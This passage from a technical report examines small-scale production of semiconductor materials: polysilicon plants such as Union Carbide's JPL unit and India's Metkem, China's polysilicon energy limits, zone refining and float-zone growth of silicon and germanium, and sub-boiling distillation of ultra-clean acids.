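Some of the best records of small-scale production come from the US government's Flat-Plate Solar Array Project, which ran from 1975 to 1986 under the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre in California. For silicon, the project aimed for a price below $10 a kilogram, in 1975 dollars, from large plants making more than 1,000 tonnes a year. Lutwack (1986), in *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells*, describes 11 processes the project investigated. The table lists six that made silicon in useful amounts or in a small test plant.

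| Developer | Process | Scale reached | Purity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | Silane, deposited on hot rods | 100 tonnes a year | 0.021 ppb boron, 0.119 ppb phosphorus |
| Hemlock | Dichlorosilane, deposited on hot rods | One medium-sized reactor | Semiconductor grade |
| J.C. Schumacher | Bromine compounds in place of chlorosilanes | 1 tonne a year | "High-purity", without figures |
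| JPL | Silane in a fluidised bed | Up to 3.5 kg an hour | Metals below detection limits |
| AeroChem | Silicon tetrachloride burned with sodium vapour | 1.5 kg an hour | Metals at 1 to 10 ppm or lower in early runs |
| Battelle | Silicon tetrachloride reacted with zinc vapour | A reactor 5 cm across | Needed heating to drive off leftover zinc |

Union Carbide's unit shows most clearly what a small plant can do. It made silane from trichlorosilane, distilled it, and deposited the silicon in rod reactors licensed from Komatsu. It produced its first polysilicon in February 1983. The boron and phosphorus figures in the table are from the second run with pure silane, which also gave a resistivity of 898 ohm-centimetres.

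These measurements agree with one another. If the figures are parts by atoms, phosphorus exceeds boron by 0.098 ppb, or 4.9 × 10¹² atoms per cubic centimetre. Silicon with that many spare electrons should have a resistivity of about 910 ohm-centimetres, almost exactly what Union Carbide measured. The boron would be low enough for Electronic 1, the second-strictest class in the Chinese standard, but the phosphorus would just miss the 100 ppt limit for Electronic 2, so the batch would fall into Electronic 3. This is very good for a plant in its first weeks, and Lutwack reports that later analyses found the product purer than semiconductor grade.

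The project first planned a 25-tonne unit. JPL later considered that size "probably impracticably small" and asked Union Carbide to compare it with a 100-tonne unit. The larger unit would cost $4.5 million and the smaller one $4.0 million. Both would need the same site, but the smaller one would also need some unconventional and less suitable equipment. These estimates imply a scaling exponent of less than 0.1, far below the usual 0.6, so capacity has little effect on the cost of plants this small.

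A small plant would therefore be expensive for the reference fab, but not absurdly so. If a 1.5-tonne unit still cost $4 million and ran for ten years, it would add $33 to the cost of each of the fab's wafers, excluding interest and running costs. That is roughly $150 in today's money, or three to four times the price of a finished blank wafer.

The unit cost more than estimated. Budget cuts in 1981 ended the government's funding when most of the equipment was in place in Indiana. Union Carbide took ownership of the equipment, which had cost $2.8 million, and in return agreed to move the unit to Washington state, finish it and run it for a year. JPL expected this to cost the company more than $6.4 million. By 1985, Union Carbide had opened a 1,200-tonne plant based on the design.

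Hemlock's process used dichlorosilane (SiH₂Cl₂), which has one chlorine atom fewer than trichlorosilane and deposits silicon more readily. In Hemlock's reactor, 37% of it became silicon in a single pass, compared with about 25% for trichlorosilane in ordinary plants, and deposition used about 90 kWh per kilogram. But dichlorosilane catches fire at low and unpredictable temperatures and tends to detonate when mixed with air in a closed space. Hemlock redesigned the process so that the plant diluted the compound with hydrogen as soon as it left the distillation column and never stored any. By 1986 there was no sign that anyone had used the process commercially.

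The fluidised beds had high output, but they contaminated the silicon. Running continuously at its top rate, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's reactor would have made 30 tonnes a year, enough for 20 reference fabs. The laboratory's *Silicon production in a fluidized bed reactor* gives a detection limit for iron of 0.6 ppm by atoms, about 600 times what Electronic 3 allows for all metals together, so the test could not show whether the silicon was pure enough for chips. Union Carbide's fluidised bed had a nickel-alloy wall, and the moving particles scraped metal off it. Quartz or polysilicon liners reduced the contamination, but not enough to reach semiconductor grade, and the quartz often cracked as the reactor cooled.

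### Metkem: 25 tonnes a year

The Indian company Metkem Silicon was running a 25-tonne unit within a decade of JPL's verdict on units of that size. *Silicon technology in India* (Murthy, 2014) gives the fullest account of the company and of the dispute over whether India should import the technology instead. H. S. Gopala Krishna Murthy had headed silicon research at Metkem's parent company since 1978, so he is well informed but not neutral.

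The project began with the chemist A. R. Vasudeva Murthy, in whose group the author had studied, and the physicist G. Suryan, both at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. They needed more chlorine and hydrogen than a university could easily buy, so they approached a chemical company at Mettur that made both, and it paid for their research from 1971. By the end of 1977 the company was making silicon tetrachloride (STC) on a large scale and turning it into ethyl silicate, which sold well abroad. It then had both ingredients for making silicon, because its chlorine plant also produced hydrogen.

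In February 1978 the team set up a reactor in the maintenance shed of the boiler room. It had an aluminium base plate, a quartz bell jar and a hairpin of tantalum wire. A still purified the STC, and sulfuric acid dried the hydrogen. After about 24 hours the hairpin carried nearly 100 g of silicon, slightly less than the reference fab needs for one wafer. The team moved on to larger reactors that made 1 kg and then 10 kg per run, and by 1982 it was running one that made 100 kg. Fifteen runs a year in that reactor would supply the reference fab.

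An American test is the best evidence that this equipment made good silicon. Metkem wanted to buy crystal-growing machines from the Californian company Siltec, which asked for a sample of Metkem's polysilicon before it would guarantee the machines' performance. The laboratory MIDAC tested the sample for Siltec and reported in January 1984 that it was as good as any made elsewhere. Metkem had not yet built its 25-tonne plant, so the sample must have come from the pilot reactors. The article gives no impurity figures, and one small sample is little evidence of how much the quality varied.

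### The cancelled Hemlock contract

India's Department of Electronics did not believe in the local process. It wanted a 200-tonne plant with technology from Hemlock, as part of a project costing 2 billion rupees. The rival department for renewable energy objected that 200 tonnes was more than India could use, and that silicon from the plant would cost three to four times the market price. It also complained that Hemlock's offer left out the production of trichlorosilane and the disposal of STC.

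The American government at first refused to let the technology go to India. It lifted the restriction within a week of the MIDAC result, which Murthy calls a coincidence. The Department of Electronics then signed a $14.2 million contract and paid $6.7 million of it for the technology.

After Rajiv Gandhi became prime minister in late 1984, Vasudeva Murthy persuaded him to give Metkem a year to prove itself. The company began building in April 1985 and finished in February 1986, and the plant produced its first silicon by early April. Local suppliers provided almost 99% of the equipment, including metal reactors that ran above atmospheric pressure. The prime minister's office had to step in twice, once to secure argon for welding and other fabrication, and once when the state electricity board refused to connect the plant during a power shortage.

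The renewable energy department sent 30 kg of the silicon to Japan, where the results were excellent, and had some of it made into solar cells in India. When a rumour spread that Metkem had secretly imported the material, officials from both departments stayed at the plant for several days and watched it being made. The government then cancelled the Hemlock contract and lost the $6.7 million it had paid.

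At 125 g a wafer, 25 tonnes a year is enough for 200,000 wafers, or about 17 reference fabs.

### How Metkem recycled

The plant recycled most of its by-products, although it was small enough for recycling to look like a marginal investment. A flow sheet in Murthy (2009), in *Development of the IISc Silicon Project*, a set of slides, shows how the 1986 design worked:

1. Gas left the deposition reactor at about three times atmospheric pressure, and a compressor raised this to about 20 times.
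2. Refrigeration in two stages, to −10°C and then −40°C, condensed the chlorosilanes.
3. Water and then caustic soda washed the hydrogen chloride out of the remaining hydrogen, which went back to the reactor.
4. Distillation separated the condensed trichlorosilane from the STC.
5. The STC reacted with hydrogen and crude silicon to make more trichlorosilane.

The third step saved a lot of equipment. A large plant recovers its hydrogen chloride dry and reuses it, while Metkem washed it out of the gas with water and sent the dilute acid to an existing treatment plant on the site. The washed gas then had to be dried thoroughly, and the flow sheet includes a unit to remove water, oxygen and mercury. The mercury probably came from the neighbouring chlorine plant, which supplied the make-up hydrogen.

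The last step, hydrochlorination, is more surprising because many Chinese companies with far larger plants later struggled to run it. Metkem's design shows that a 25-tonne plant can include it. The slides don't give its yield or how often it broke down.

### Why Metkem closed

Within a few months the plant had made more than 10 tonnes of polysilicon, but nobody in India wanted to buy it. Metkem's own crystal-growing furnace could use only about 5 tonnes. Indian solar companies bought finished wafers from abroad, so Metkem had to learn to grow crystals and cut wafers itself. It struggled to get silica crucibles, graphite heaters, saw blades and pure argon. It paid import duty on many of these supplies, while its customers could import wafers duty-free.

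Metkem did no better in the chip market. It built cleanrooms and polishing lines for electronic wafers, and Bharat Electronics, a state-owned manufacturer, found several batches satisfactory but would buy only test wafers. Murthy calls its reasons "lame excuses", though a chipmaker might reasonably hesitate to depend on a new supplier with one small plant.

In 1990 the state electricity board withdrew the cheap power it had promised. Metkem also lost money on an early wire saw that never worked properly. By 1992 it had stopped making operating losses, but then Russian producers began selling off old stocks of wafers at very low prices. A German polysilicon maker then offered Metkem reject material from the chip industry, such as the ends of crystals, which was good enough for solar cells and cost about 30% of what Metkem spent making its own polysilicon. Metkem accepted and closed its polysilicon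 plant at the end of 1993.

Murthy believes that the established producers acted as a cartel and made the offer to remove a competitor. The simpler explanation is that most solar companies relied on such scrap at the time, and no plant of any size could make new silicon as cheaply as others could sell their waste. Metkem benefited from the exchange at first, as its wafer business made good profits using imported silicon from 1995 to 2002.

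Murthy says that before the closure, Metkem had cut its electricity use enough for its polysilicon to cost about the same as new polysilicon elsewhere. That is surprising, because scaling down Yaws and colleagues' estimate gave a total cost per kilogram about 3.3 times as high at 25 tonnes a year as at 1,000 tonnes. Local equipment, low wages, and government grants and loans might explain some of the difference, but Murthy gives no cost figures to check.

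The solar boom led the parent company, by then called Chemplast, to decide in 2005 to make polysilicon again. It had sold the old plant for scrap, and no established producer would license a process, so it built a new plant with technology from a former employee. This was apparently Murthy, since his slides describe the design he proposed to the company after leaving. Chemplast meant to open the plant in March 2007, when prices were very high, but regular production began only in July 2008. Prices then collapsed, and the plant closed in May 2009.

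### Other small producers

Metkem had a local rival, Siltronics, which avoided chlorosilanes by making silane from magnesium silicide. Siltronics also grew its own crystals and cut them into wafers up to 3 inches across. It closed in 1986 because it could not grow crystals wide enough for 4-inch wafers, not because its silicon was too impure.

China had made polysilicon since the 1960s without building a large industry. China Chemical Reporter puts national output at 80 tonnes in 2005, though that would supply more than 50 reference fabs. It attributes the low output to outdated technology, small plants and high consumption of energy and materials. Output reached 287 tonnes in 2006 and 4,515 tonnes in 2008, and by the end of 2011 the country had 43 producers.

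The price of polysilicon fell from $59 a kilogram in July 2011 to $24 in August 2012, and by the end of October only five to seven of the 43 were still producing. Small and medium-sized companies suffered most because their costs were highest. As with Metkem, these plants closed because cheaper silicon was available elsewhere, and there is little sign that poor purity was a cause.

### China's new energy limits

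China is using energy rules to keep old plants closed. Its industry ministry inspected more than 40 polysilicon producers in 2025, partly to help it write a stricter standard, according to Caixin Global (2025). The final standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets limits in kilograms of coal equivalent, with each kilowatt-hour of electricity counted as 0.1229 kg.

The table gives the limits for plants that use trichlorosilane. The earlier and draft limits come from OPIS's *China Tightens Polysilicon Energy Standards, Industry Split on Impact*, and the final limits come from pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026). The last column assumes that all the energy is electricity.

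| Grade | Earlier limit, kg of coal per kg of silicon | Draft of September 2025 | Final limit | Final limit in kWh per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 41 |
| 2 (new, expanded or upgraded plants) | 8.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 45 |
| 3 (existing plants) | 10.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 51 |

The last cut, from 6.4 to 6.3, was small but affects many plants. According to an industry estimate cited by pv magazine, 84% of capacity could meet the draft limit but only 45% could meet the final one. SMM's *Could Half of Polysilicon Capacity Be Phased Out?* (2026) quotes an expert who gave similar figures of about 80% and perhaps 50%.

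Far less working capacity is likely to close. Fang (2026) estimates in *Polysilicon energy standard issued* that 60% of operating capacity already complies and that the rest is close enough to comply with better heat recovery or fuller use of the equipment. OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers* reports that most of the worst performers date from before 2018 and are already idle. One of its industry sources expects no real effect before 2028. The rule will mainly stop idle plants from restarting, since upgrading an old one often costs more than 100 million yuan and polysilicon sells for only 31 to 33 yuan a kilogram.

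The standard sets no minimum size, but it could still exclude small plants. Reactors with 12 to 24 rods use 90 to 200 kWh per kilogram for deposition alone, two to four times the limit for a whole new plant. Electronic-grade plants would also fail if they use the 92 to 124 kWh per kilogram that Brailovsky and colleagues estimate. China's 2010 entry rules set a looser energy limit for electronic-grade polysilicon than for solar-grade, and a small electronic-grade plant in China would need a similar allowance under the new standard.

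## Zone refining and float-zone growth in small batches

Unlike the Siemens process, which purifies a liquid, zone refining purifies a solid bar. The main equipment is a heating coil that moves slowly along the bar and melts a narrow band, called the zone. As the coil moves, solid melts at the front of the zone and liquid refreezes at the back. Most impurities dissolve better in the liquid than in the solid, so the zone carries them towards the far end of the bar, which the operator cuts off. The method works on a bar of a kilogram or two, so laboratories can use it as well as factories.

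### What one pass removes

The segregation coefficient, k, is the concentration of an impurity in the freezing solid divided by its concentration in the melt. Pfann (1953), in *Principles of Zone-Melting*, worked out what follows from it. Suppose the bar starts with the same concentration everywhere and the melt is well mixed. Each time the zone advances a little, it takes in solid at the original concentration and leaves behind solid with k times the concentration of the melt. Adding up these small steps gives:

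C(x) = C₀ [1 − (1 − k) exp(−kx/L)]

Here C₀ is the original concentration, L is the zone length, and C(x) is the concentration at distance x from the starting end after one pass. The formula holds until the zone reaches the far end of the bar. The impurities left in the melt then freeze into the last zone length, making it much less pure than the rest of the bar.

The table applies the formula to silicon. Iron, with a k of about 0.00001, stands for the metals.

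| Distance from the start | Phosphorus left (k = 0.35) | Boron left (k = 0.8) | Iron left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 80% | 0.001% |
| 1 zone length | 54% | 91% | 0.002% |
| 2 zone lengths | 68% | 96% | 0.003% |
| 5 zone lengths | 89% | 99.6% | 0.006% |

One zone-refining pass removes almost all the iron. In a bar ten zones long, it removes 22% of the phosphorus from the first eight zone lengths, but only 3% of the boron. That phosphorus reduction can still be enough to meet a purity limit. Union Carbide's early silicon had 119 ppt of phosphorus, just over the 100 ppt limit for Electronic 2, and an ideal pass would lower the average in that part of the bar to 93 ppt.

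Real passes do less than this because the zone has to move at a practical speed. Impurities pile up in a thin, still layer of liquid next to the freezing surface, and the solid takes up more of them. The effective coefficient is:

k_eff = k / [k + (1 − k) exp(−Vδ/D)]

The effective segregation coefficient for phosphorus rises from 0.35 to 0.59 as Vδ/D increases from 0 to 1, where V is the speed of the zone, δ is the thickness of the still layer of melt, and D is the diffusion coefficient of the impurity in the melt. A slower zone purifies better but occupies the machine for longer.

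### The limit of repeated passes

More passes help, but each one helps less. As impurities build up at the far end, the zone picks up more of them from the solid ahead, until it leaves behind exactly as much as it takes in. Ananna, Armani and colleagues (2026), in *Application of zone refining to the development of NaI(Tl) detectors*, give the final distribution, which apart from the tail of the bar is approximately:

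C(x) = A exp(Bx/L), where B = k(e^B − 1)

A is set by the total amount of impurity in the bar, which doesn't change. The paper concerns sodium iodide for a dark-matter experiment, but the mathematics is the same for any material. For an impurity with a k of 0.5 in a bar five zones long, the distribution hardly changes after about 20 passes. Cutting the average concentration tenfold then requires discarding as much as 40% of the bar. In a bar ten zones long, 24 passes achieve the same reduction with only 20% discarded.

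For silicon in a bar ten zones long, B is 1.83 for phosphorus and 0.43 for boron. The table shows the greatest purification that any number of passes could achieve.

| Part of the bar kept | Average phosphorus left | Average boron left |
|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 0.02% | 21% |
| First 80% | 3% | 52% |

A producer who threw away half of every zone-refined bar would reduce boron only about fivefold, while crude silicon needs a reduction of several millionfold. Boron therefore has to be removed chemically, by distillation or a similar step, before there is any solid silicon to refine. Itoh, Kawamoto and colleagues describe how Komatsu did this when it made silicon for radiation detectors. The company removed boron while generating the silane gas, then removed phosphorus with a zeolite, a porous mineral that traps the phosphorus compound. After that, it deposited the silicon and melted it zone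 by zone.

### Germanium

Germanium suits zone refining much better. *Direct Detection of MeV-Scale Dark Matter Utilizing Germanium Internal Amplification* (2017) lists segregation coefficients in germanium of 0.073 for aluminium, 0.08 for phosphorus, 0.087 for gallium and 17 for boron.

All four coefficients are far from 1, so a moving zone shifts these impurities strongly. Boron collects at the starting end and the others at the far end. Aluminium monoxide, the exception in the same paper, has a coefficient of about 1 and therefore hardly moves. Molten germanium also does little harm to a graphite or quartz container, so the bar can lie in a boat.

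The Leibniz Institute for Crystal Growth (IKZ) in Berlin has published an unusually complete record of a small germanium line. The line processed a rare isotope for LEGEND, a nuclear physics experiment, so it was important to waste as little as possible. *Hydrogen reduction of enriched germanium dioxide and zone-refining for the LEGEND experiment* (Gradwohl, Moras and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team turned 33 kg of oxide powder into 23 kg of metal by heating it in hydrogen, 1.2 kg at a time. They then refined the metal in a machine they had built themselves, with four tubes and a coil around each.

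A standard run took 2.4 kg of germanium through 16 passes in 48 hours, at 5 mm a minute. On average, 74% of each fresh load came out pure enough, and the team collected the rejected ends and refined them again. After 13 runs, 94% of the metal met the target, 5% remained as impure ends, and about 1% was lost. The runs took 26 days of machine time and produced 21.7 kg, or 0.83 kg a day.

The target was a resistivity of 50 ohm-centimetres, which the industry takes to mean 6N or better. At room temperature, heat frees enough electrons to limit even pure germanium to about this resistivity, so the test can't distinguish 6N from anything purer. Radiation detectors need much purer germanium, with a net impurity concentration of about 10¹⁰ atoms per cubic centimetre, or one atom in 4 trillion (12N).

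The University of South Dakota reaches this standard in its own laboratory. *Machine-Learning Optimization of Detector-Grade Yield in High-Purity Germanium Crystal Growth* (Prem, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group gives each bar seven zone-refining passes, measures its electrical properties at several points, and gives it seven more. *Depletion-limited Effective Hall mobility in Micrometer-Scale High-Purity Germanium Crystals* (2025) reports that refining reduces net impurities in commercial bars from 10¹³–10¹⁴ per cubic centimetre to 2–3 × 10¹¹. The group then purifies the germanium further by the Czochralski method, melting it in a quartz crucible and pulling a crystal 8 to 8.5 cm across from the melt.

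| Laboratory and step | Batch | Passes or time | Purity reached | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKZ, zone refining | 2.4 kg | 16 passes in 48 hours | 6N or better | 68 to 81% per fresh load, 94% after recycling ends |
| South Dakota, zone refining | – | 14 passes | 2–3 × 10¹¹ per cm³ | 80% |
| South Dakota, crystal growth | One crystal, 8 to 8.5 cm across | 8 to 10 hours | About 10¹⁰ per cm³ | Mostly below 25% |

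The 80% yield comes from *Enhancing Sensitivity in Ge-Based Rare-Event Physics Experiments through Underground Crystal Growth* (2024), which says the procedure took 15 years to develop. Other groups get similar results from zone refining. *The Processing of Enriched Germanium for the MAJORANA DEMONSTRATOR* (2017) reports that 65 to 80% of a bar was usable after its first refining, and that 98.3% of the germanium met the standard after the ends were refined again. IKZ also grows its own high-purity crystals and routinely produces them at 1.5 kg, according to the *LEGEND-1000 Preconceptual Design Report* (2021).

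Growing detector crystals is much less reliable than refining the bars. The South Dakota group grows a crystal every week, but only one in three or four yields a usable detector. Prem and colleagues analysed 48 crystals from about four years of work. Weekly growth would have produced about 200, so the 48 may be mostly the successful ones, yet few of them were more than 30% detector grade.

The net figure also slightly overstates the material's purity, because it is the difference between acceptors and donors, which cancel each other. Prem and colleagues note that the best part of a crystal often lies just before the point where donors overtake acceptors, so some of its apparent purity comes from this cancellation. Still, a fab could use much less pure material. Bars straight from South Dakota's zone refiner have a lower net impurity than the 5 × 10¹¹ acceptors per cubic centimetre that China's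 strictest polysilicon class allows.

### Silicon without a crucible

Silicon can't be zone-refined in a boat. According to *Floating Zone Growth of Silicon*, a handbook chapter by Muiznieks, Virbulis and colleagues, it melts at 1,413°C and reacts with every boat material, including quartz. It also sticks to the boat and cracks as it cools. Crystal growers melt silicon in quartz crucibles for the Czochralski method, but the crucible slowly dissolves and adds oxygen to the crystal.

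The float-zone method, invented in the early 1950s, grows crystals without a container. A polysilicon rod hangs above a flat, single-turn copper or silver coil, and the growing crystal stands below it. The coil carries a current that alternates about 3 million times a second, which heats the silicon without contact by inducing currents in it. Cold silicon conducts too poorly for this, so the operator preheats the tip of the rod to more than 450°C. A drop of melt then forms and hangs from the rod by surface tension.

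The operator raises a seed crystal into the drop and draws it down quickly to form a neck 2 to 3 mm thick. Dislocations (faults in the stacking of the atoms) run out through the sides of the neck within a few centimetres. The operator then widens the crystal to its full diameter and feeds the rod down through the coil while lowering the crystal beneath it.

Surface tension can hold up a zone of molten silicon only about 17 mm tall. Wide crystals are still possible because the melt passes through the hole in the coil as a neck about 20 mm across and then spreads out on top of the crystal, which keeps the zone short. Muiznieks and Riemann attribute the present diameter limit of 200 mm to electric arcs across the slit in the coil and to crystals bursting under thermal stress. The reference fab uses 200 mm wafers, the largest the method can supply.

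Float-zone silicon can reach purities of up to 11N, according to *Float-Zone process* by PVA TePla, a German maker of float-zone machines. A comparison by NPTEL, an Indian provider of university courses, puts its oxygen content below 10¹⁶ atoms per cubic centimetre (0.2 ppm by atoms), compared with more than 10¹⁸ in crucible-grown silicon. Each further pass of the molten zone removes more of the metals and some of the phosphorus.

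Phosphorus also evaporates from the melt. *High-purity silicon crystal growth investigations*, a NASA report, concluded that evaporation contributes substantially to purification when the float-zone process runs in a vacuum. Production machines usually run in argon at 0.5 to 5 bar instead, because the gas helps prevent arcs. A small producer could make a purifying pass in a vacuum on a narrow rod, which needs less coil voltage, but would probably need argon for a wide crystal.

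Zone refining and float-zone growth do not remove boron, so the crystal can be only about as free of boron as the rod. A patent application, the European Patent Office's *Polycrystalline silicon* (1990), describes rods that yield crystals with a resistivity of at least 10,000 ohm-centimetres within two passes. The rods start with less than 15 ppt of boron and less than 20 ppt of phosphorus by atoms, which means that most of the purification is done chemically before the crystal is grown.

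### Why most chips use crucible-grown silicon

Despite its purity, float-zone silicon has fallen from 20% of production in the 1980s to about 5%, according to Muiznieks and colleagues. It is now used mainly in high-voltage electronics. It has declined partly because it contains very little oxygen, and a little oxygen is useful. Oxygen strengthens the wafer against dislocations in the furnace and forms tiny precipitates that trap stray metals away from the transistors, an effect called gettering. In *Potential Productivity Benefits of Float-Zone vs Czochralski Crystal Growth*, a 1980s talk, Abe reported that nitrogen restores the strength at about a hundredth of the oxygen concentration. The lack of gettering would matter more to a small fab than to a large one if the small fab's acids and water contained more metals.

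The other difficulty is that the float-zone method needs a straight, crack-free cylindrical rod, whereas a crucible can be filled with broken chunks. The crystal's diameter can differ from the rod's by only about 25%, so a 200 mm crystal needs a rod at least 160 mm thick. The small Siemens reactor sketched earlier for the reference fab grows rods to 100 mm, which would limit the crystals to 125 mm. To make 200 mm crystals, the reactor would need more space and longer runs, since growing a rod from 10 mm to 160 mm at 1 mm an hour would take about 150 hours. Otherwise, the fab would need to use smaller wafers.

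*Low embodied energy and carbon high lifetime silicon boules* (2026) proposes growing the silicon rod from trichlorosilane inside the float-zone process instead of making it separately. This would suit a small plant because one machine would replace two, but the results so far come from modelling.

### Output of one machine

A float-zone machine is far too productive for the reference fab. Muiznieks and colleagues give a maximum growth rate of 3 mm a minute for a dislocation-free crystal 150 mm across. The output follows from the area of the crystal, the growth rate and the density of silicon:

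177 cm² × 0.3 cm/min × 2.33 g/cm³ ≈ 124 g/min

This is 7.4 kg an hour, or 178 kg in a day of uninterrupted growth. A 200 mm crystal has to grow more slowly, but at an assumed 2 mm a minute it would gain 8.8 kg an hour, or about 210 kg a day.

The reference fab uses 1.5 tonnes of polysilicon a year, or 4.1 kg a day, so one machine could process the whole year's supply in about a week of growth. In practice the machine would grow separate crystals. A crystal 200 mm across and a metre long weighs 73 kg and takes just over eight hours to grow, not counting the neck, the cone and the cooling. The fab would need about 20 a year, or one every two and a half weeks.

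A float-zone machine is tall but needs little floor space. The model described in PVA TePla's *Precise Process Control and Highest Purity* grows crystals of up to 200 mm, stands 11.6 metres high and occupies 5 by 6 metres. The company also sells a smaller model, which polysilicon producers use to turn samples into crystals for testing.

### Purifying silicon without chlorosilanes

Since zone refining can't remove boron, a producer who wants to avoid chlorosilanes needs some other way to do it. Metallurgists have developed several for solar cells, and their product is called upgraded metallurgical silicon. Forniés, in *Polysilicon vs. upgraded metallurgical-grade silicon (UMG-Si)*, describes the main steps:

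- Molten slag, usually a mixture of oxides or fluorides, draws boron out of molten silicon.
- A vacuum above the stirred melt draws off phosphorus as vapour.
- Directional solidification freezes the melt slowly from one side and pushes the metals into the last part to freeze, which the producer discards.

These steps use furnaces instead of distillation columns, and Forniés estimates their capital costs at about a third of a polysilicon plant's. But three producers publish limits of 200 to 300 ppb boron and 600 to 740 ppb phosphorus by weight. The boron limits equal 520 to 780 ppb by atoms, roughly 200 to 300 times the 2.7 ppb of stray dopants that an ordinary wafer can tolerate.

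The phosphorus cancels much of the boron, but unevenly, because it builds up in the melt as a crystal grows. The last part of the crystal can turn from p-type, where boron dominates, to n-type, where phosphorus does. Forniés adds that upgraded silicon contains too much carbon for direct use in single-crystal wafers. Repeated zone refining would remove most of the phosphorus, but leave at least a fifth of the boron even in the best half of the bar. Upgraded silicon works for solar cells and might be a cleaner raw material for a chlorosilane plant, but producing it doesn't replace the plant.

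### Machine time, rejected ends and skill

Machine time is the smallest of the costs for silicon. Abe found that two passes yield more usable single crystal than one, and even with two, the reference fab's machine would grow silicon for only about two weeks a year. Germanium takes longer because it needs many passes. At IKZ's rate, refining 4.1 kg a day would take five machines.

Rejected ends are a bigger source of loss. At IKZ, recycling them took four of 13 runs, almost a third of the machine time, and produced 28% of the finished metal. Recycling can also spread contamination. In South Dakota's crystals, impurities inherited from earlier crystals were among the strongest predictors of a poor yield. With silicon, shorter crystals lose a larger share of their length. If a grower discards 20 cm at each end, a one-metre crystal loses 40% and a two-metre crystal loses 20%, so short crystals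 are wasteful even when the machine has time to spare.

The cost of skilled operators is the hardest to reduce. Muiznieks and colleagues write that even experienced operators struggle to keep a large float-zone crystal within its narrow range of workable conditions. Dust, vibration or a flaw in the rod can end a run, and it is often impossible to establish the cause afterwards. Spikes of unmelted silicon, called noses, can also form on the rod and touch the coil. Frederiksen, Mirosnikov and colleagues modelled when noses form and persist in *Formation and Stability of Solid Noses During Float Zone Silicon Growth*.

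Automation can replace some of this skill. IKZ developed a controller that tracks the shape of the melt by camera and predicts how it will respond to changes in power and speed. The controller can grow the same crystal on a different machine without retuning. For germanium, Prem and colleagues trained a neural network on growth records, and it predicted the detector-grade share of a crystal to within 2.3 percentage points on average. The network needs the record of the whole run, so it can be used to explain a bad crystal afterward but not yet to correct one during growth.

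A small producer can at least tolerate frequent failures. If two out of three attempts failed, the reference fab would need about 60 runs a year, or just over one a week, and much of the spoiled silicon could go back through the machine. An operator who succeeded every time would get little practice, growing only 20 crystals a year.

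## Ultra-clean acids and other wet chemicals

A still small enough for a laboratory fume hood can make acid with only a few parts per trillion of most metals, which is cleaner than chipmaking required in the late 1990s. Distillation works because the acid evaporates and the metals hardly do. But a still this size makes only one or two litres a day, and a small fab uses several hundred litres of wet chemicals daily.

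### Distilling without boiling

When acid boils, bursting bubbles throw off fine droplets containing metals, and the vapour carries some of these droplets into the clean product. Sub-boiling distillation keeps the acid below its boiling point, so it evaporates from the surface without forming droplets.

The National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, ran stills of this kind in the early 1970s. Its chemist Thomas Murphy described them in *Accuracy in Trace Analysis* (1976), the proceedings of a 1974 symposium. Two infrared heaters warmed the surface of the acid in a quartz vessel and kept the walls above it dry, so that acid didn't creep up them. The vapour condensed on a water-cooled quartz finger, which sloped down towards an outlet, and dripped into a fluoropolymer bottle. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves quartz, so the laboratory made a separate still for it from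 a two-litre Teflon bottle. Each still stood in a hood supplied with filtered air.

| Acid | Impurities in reagent-grade feed | After sub-boiling distillation | Reduction | Largest remaining impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrochloric | 820 ppb | 6.2 ppb | 130-fold | Iron, 3 ppb |
| Nitric | 220 ppb | 2.3 ppb | 96-fold | Sodium, 1 ppb |
| Hydrofluoric | 320 ppb | 17 ppb | 19-fold | Calcium and chromium, 5 ppb each |
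| Sulfuric | 200 ppb | 27 ppb | 7-fold | Sodium, 9 ppb |

Based on the metals Murphy's group measured, the nitric acid would meet the usual limit for SEMI's Grade 3, which suppliers associate with chips from the mid to late 1990s. The other three would meet Grade 2.

Sulfuric acid improved least. Inorganic Ventures' *Trace Analysis Guide*, which reprints the results, lists 6 ppb of iron before distillation and 7 ppb after. The still may have added some iron. Murphy cites experiments in which acids picked up iron, aluminium, calcium and magnesium as they evaporated in quartz vessels.

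### Stills on sale today

Modern bench stills are slow because they heat the acid gently. The larger of the two models in Savillex's *Performance of the DST-1000 & DST-4000 Acid Purification Systems* (2021) holds 4 litres and makes 82 ml an hour, or about 2 litres a day. The smaller makes 0.9 litres a day. An infrared still from Berghof (2019) makes 1.0 to 1.2 litres a day, depending on the acid.

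Savillex's stills are much cleaner than those of the 1970s. A semiconductor laboratory that Savillex does not name distilled three acids once each in the smaller model and measured the impurities that remained. The table gives some of the results in parts per trillion (ppt).

| Element | Nitric acid | Hydrochloric acid | Hydrofluoric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | Below 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Aluminium | Below 1 | 6 | 6 |
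| Iron | 4 | 17 | 9 |
| Nickel | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copper | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Titanium | Below 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Arsenic | 2 | 6 | – |

The nitric and hydrofluoric acids would meet the Grade 5 limit of 10 ppt for each of these metals. The hydrochloric acid exceeds that limit for iron but is well within Grade 4. A newly opened bottle of commercial high-purity hydrochloric acid was worse, with 130 ppt of titanium and 29 ppt of nickel.

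Savillex sells the stills, and the laboratory started with acid that was already fairly clean, with about 1 ppb of impurities. Ordinary reagent acid has hundreds of ppb. Based on the reductions Murphy reported, a producer starting with reagent acid would need to distill it at least twice.

Some impurities evaporate with the acid, however many times it is distilled. In Murphy's tests, chromium in perchloric acid fell only from 10 ppb to 9, probably because it had formed a volatile compound. Pinta (1977), in *Trace Analysis Applicable to the Determination of Minor Impurities in Chemicals*, lists boron, arsenic, germanium and mercury among the elements that partly escape when an acid evaporates. Boron and arsenic are dopants, so a chipmaker has to check for them separately. The laboratory that tested Savillex's distillation unit did not report a result for boron.

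### A different route for each chemical

Nitric acid is the easiest of the three to distil. The concentrated acid on sale is close to its azeotrope, the composition at which liquid and vapour have the same strength, so it comes out of the still about as strong as it went in. The azeotropes of hydrochloric and hydrofluoric acid are at 20% and 37%, below the 37% and 49% at which fabs commonly buy them.

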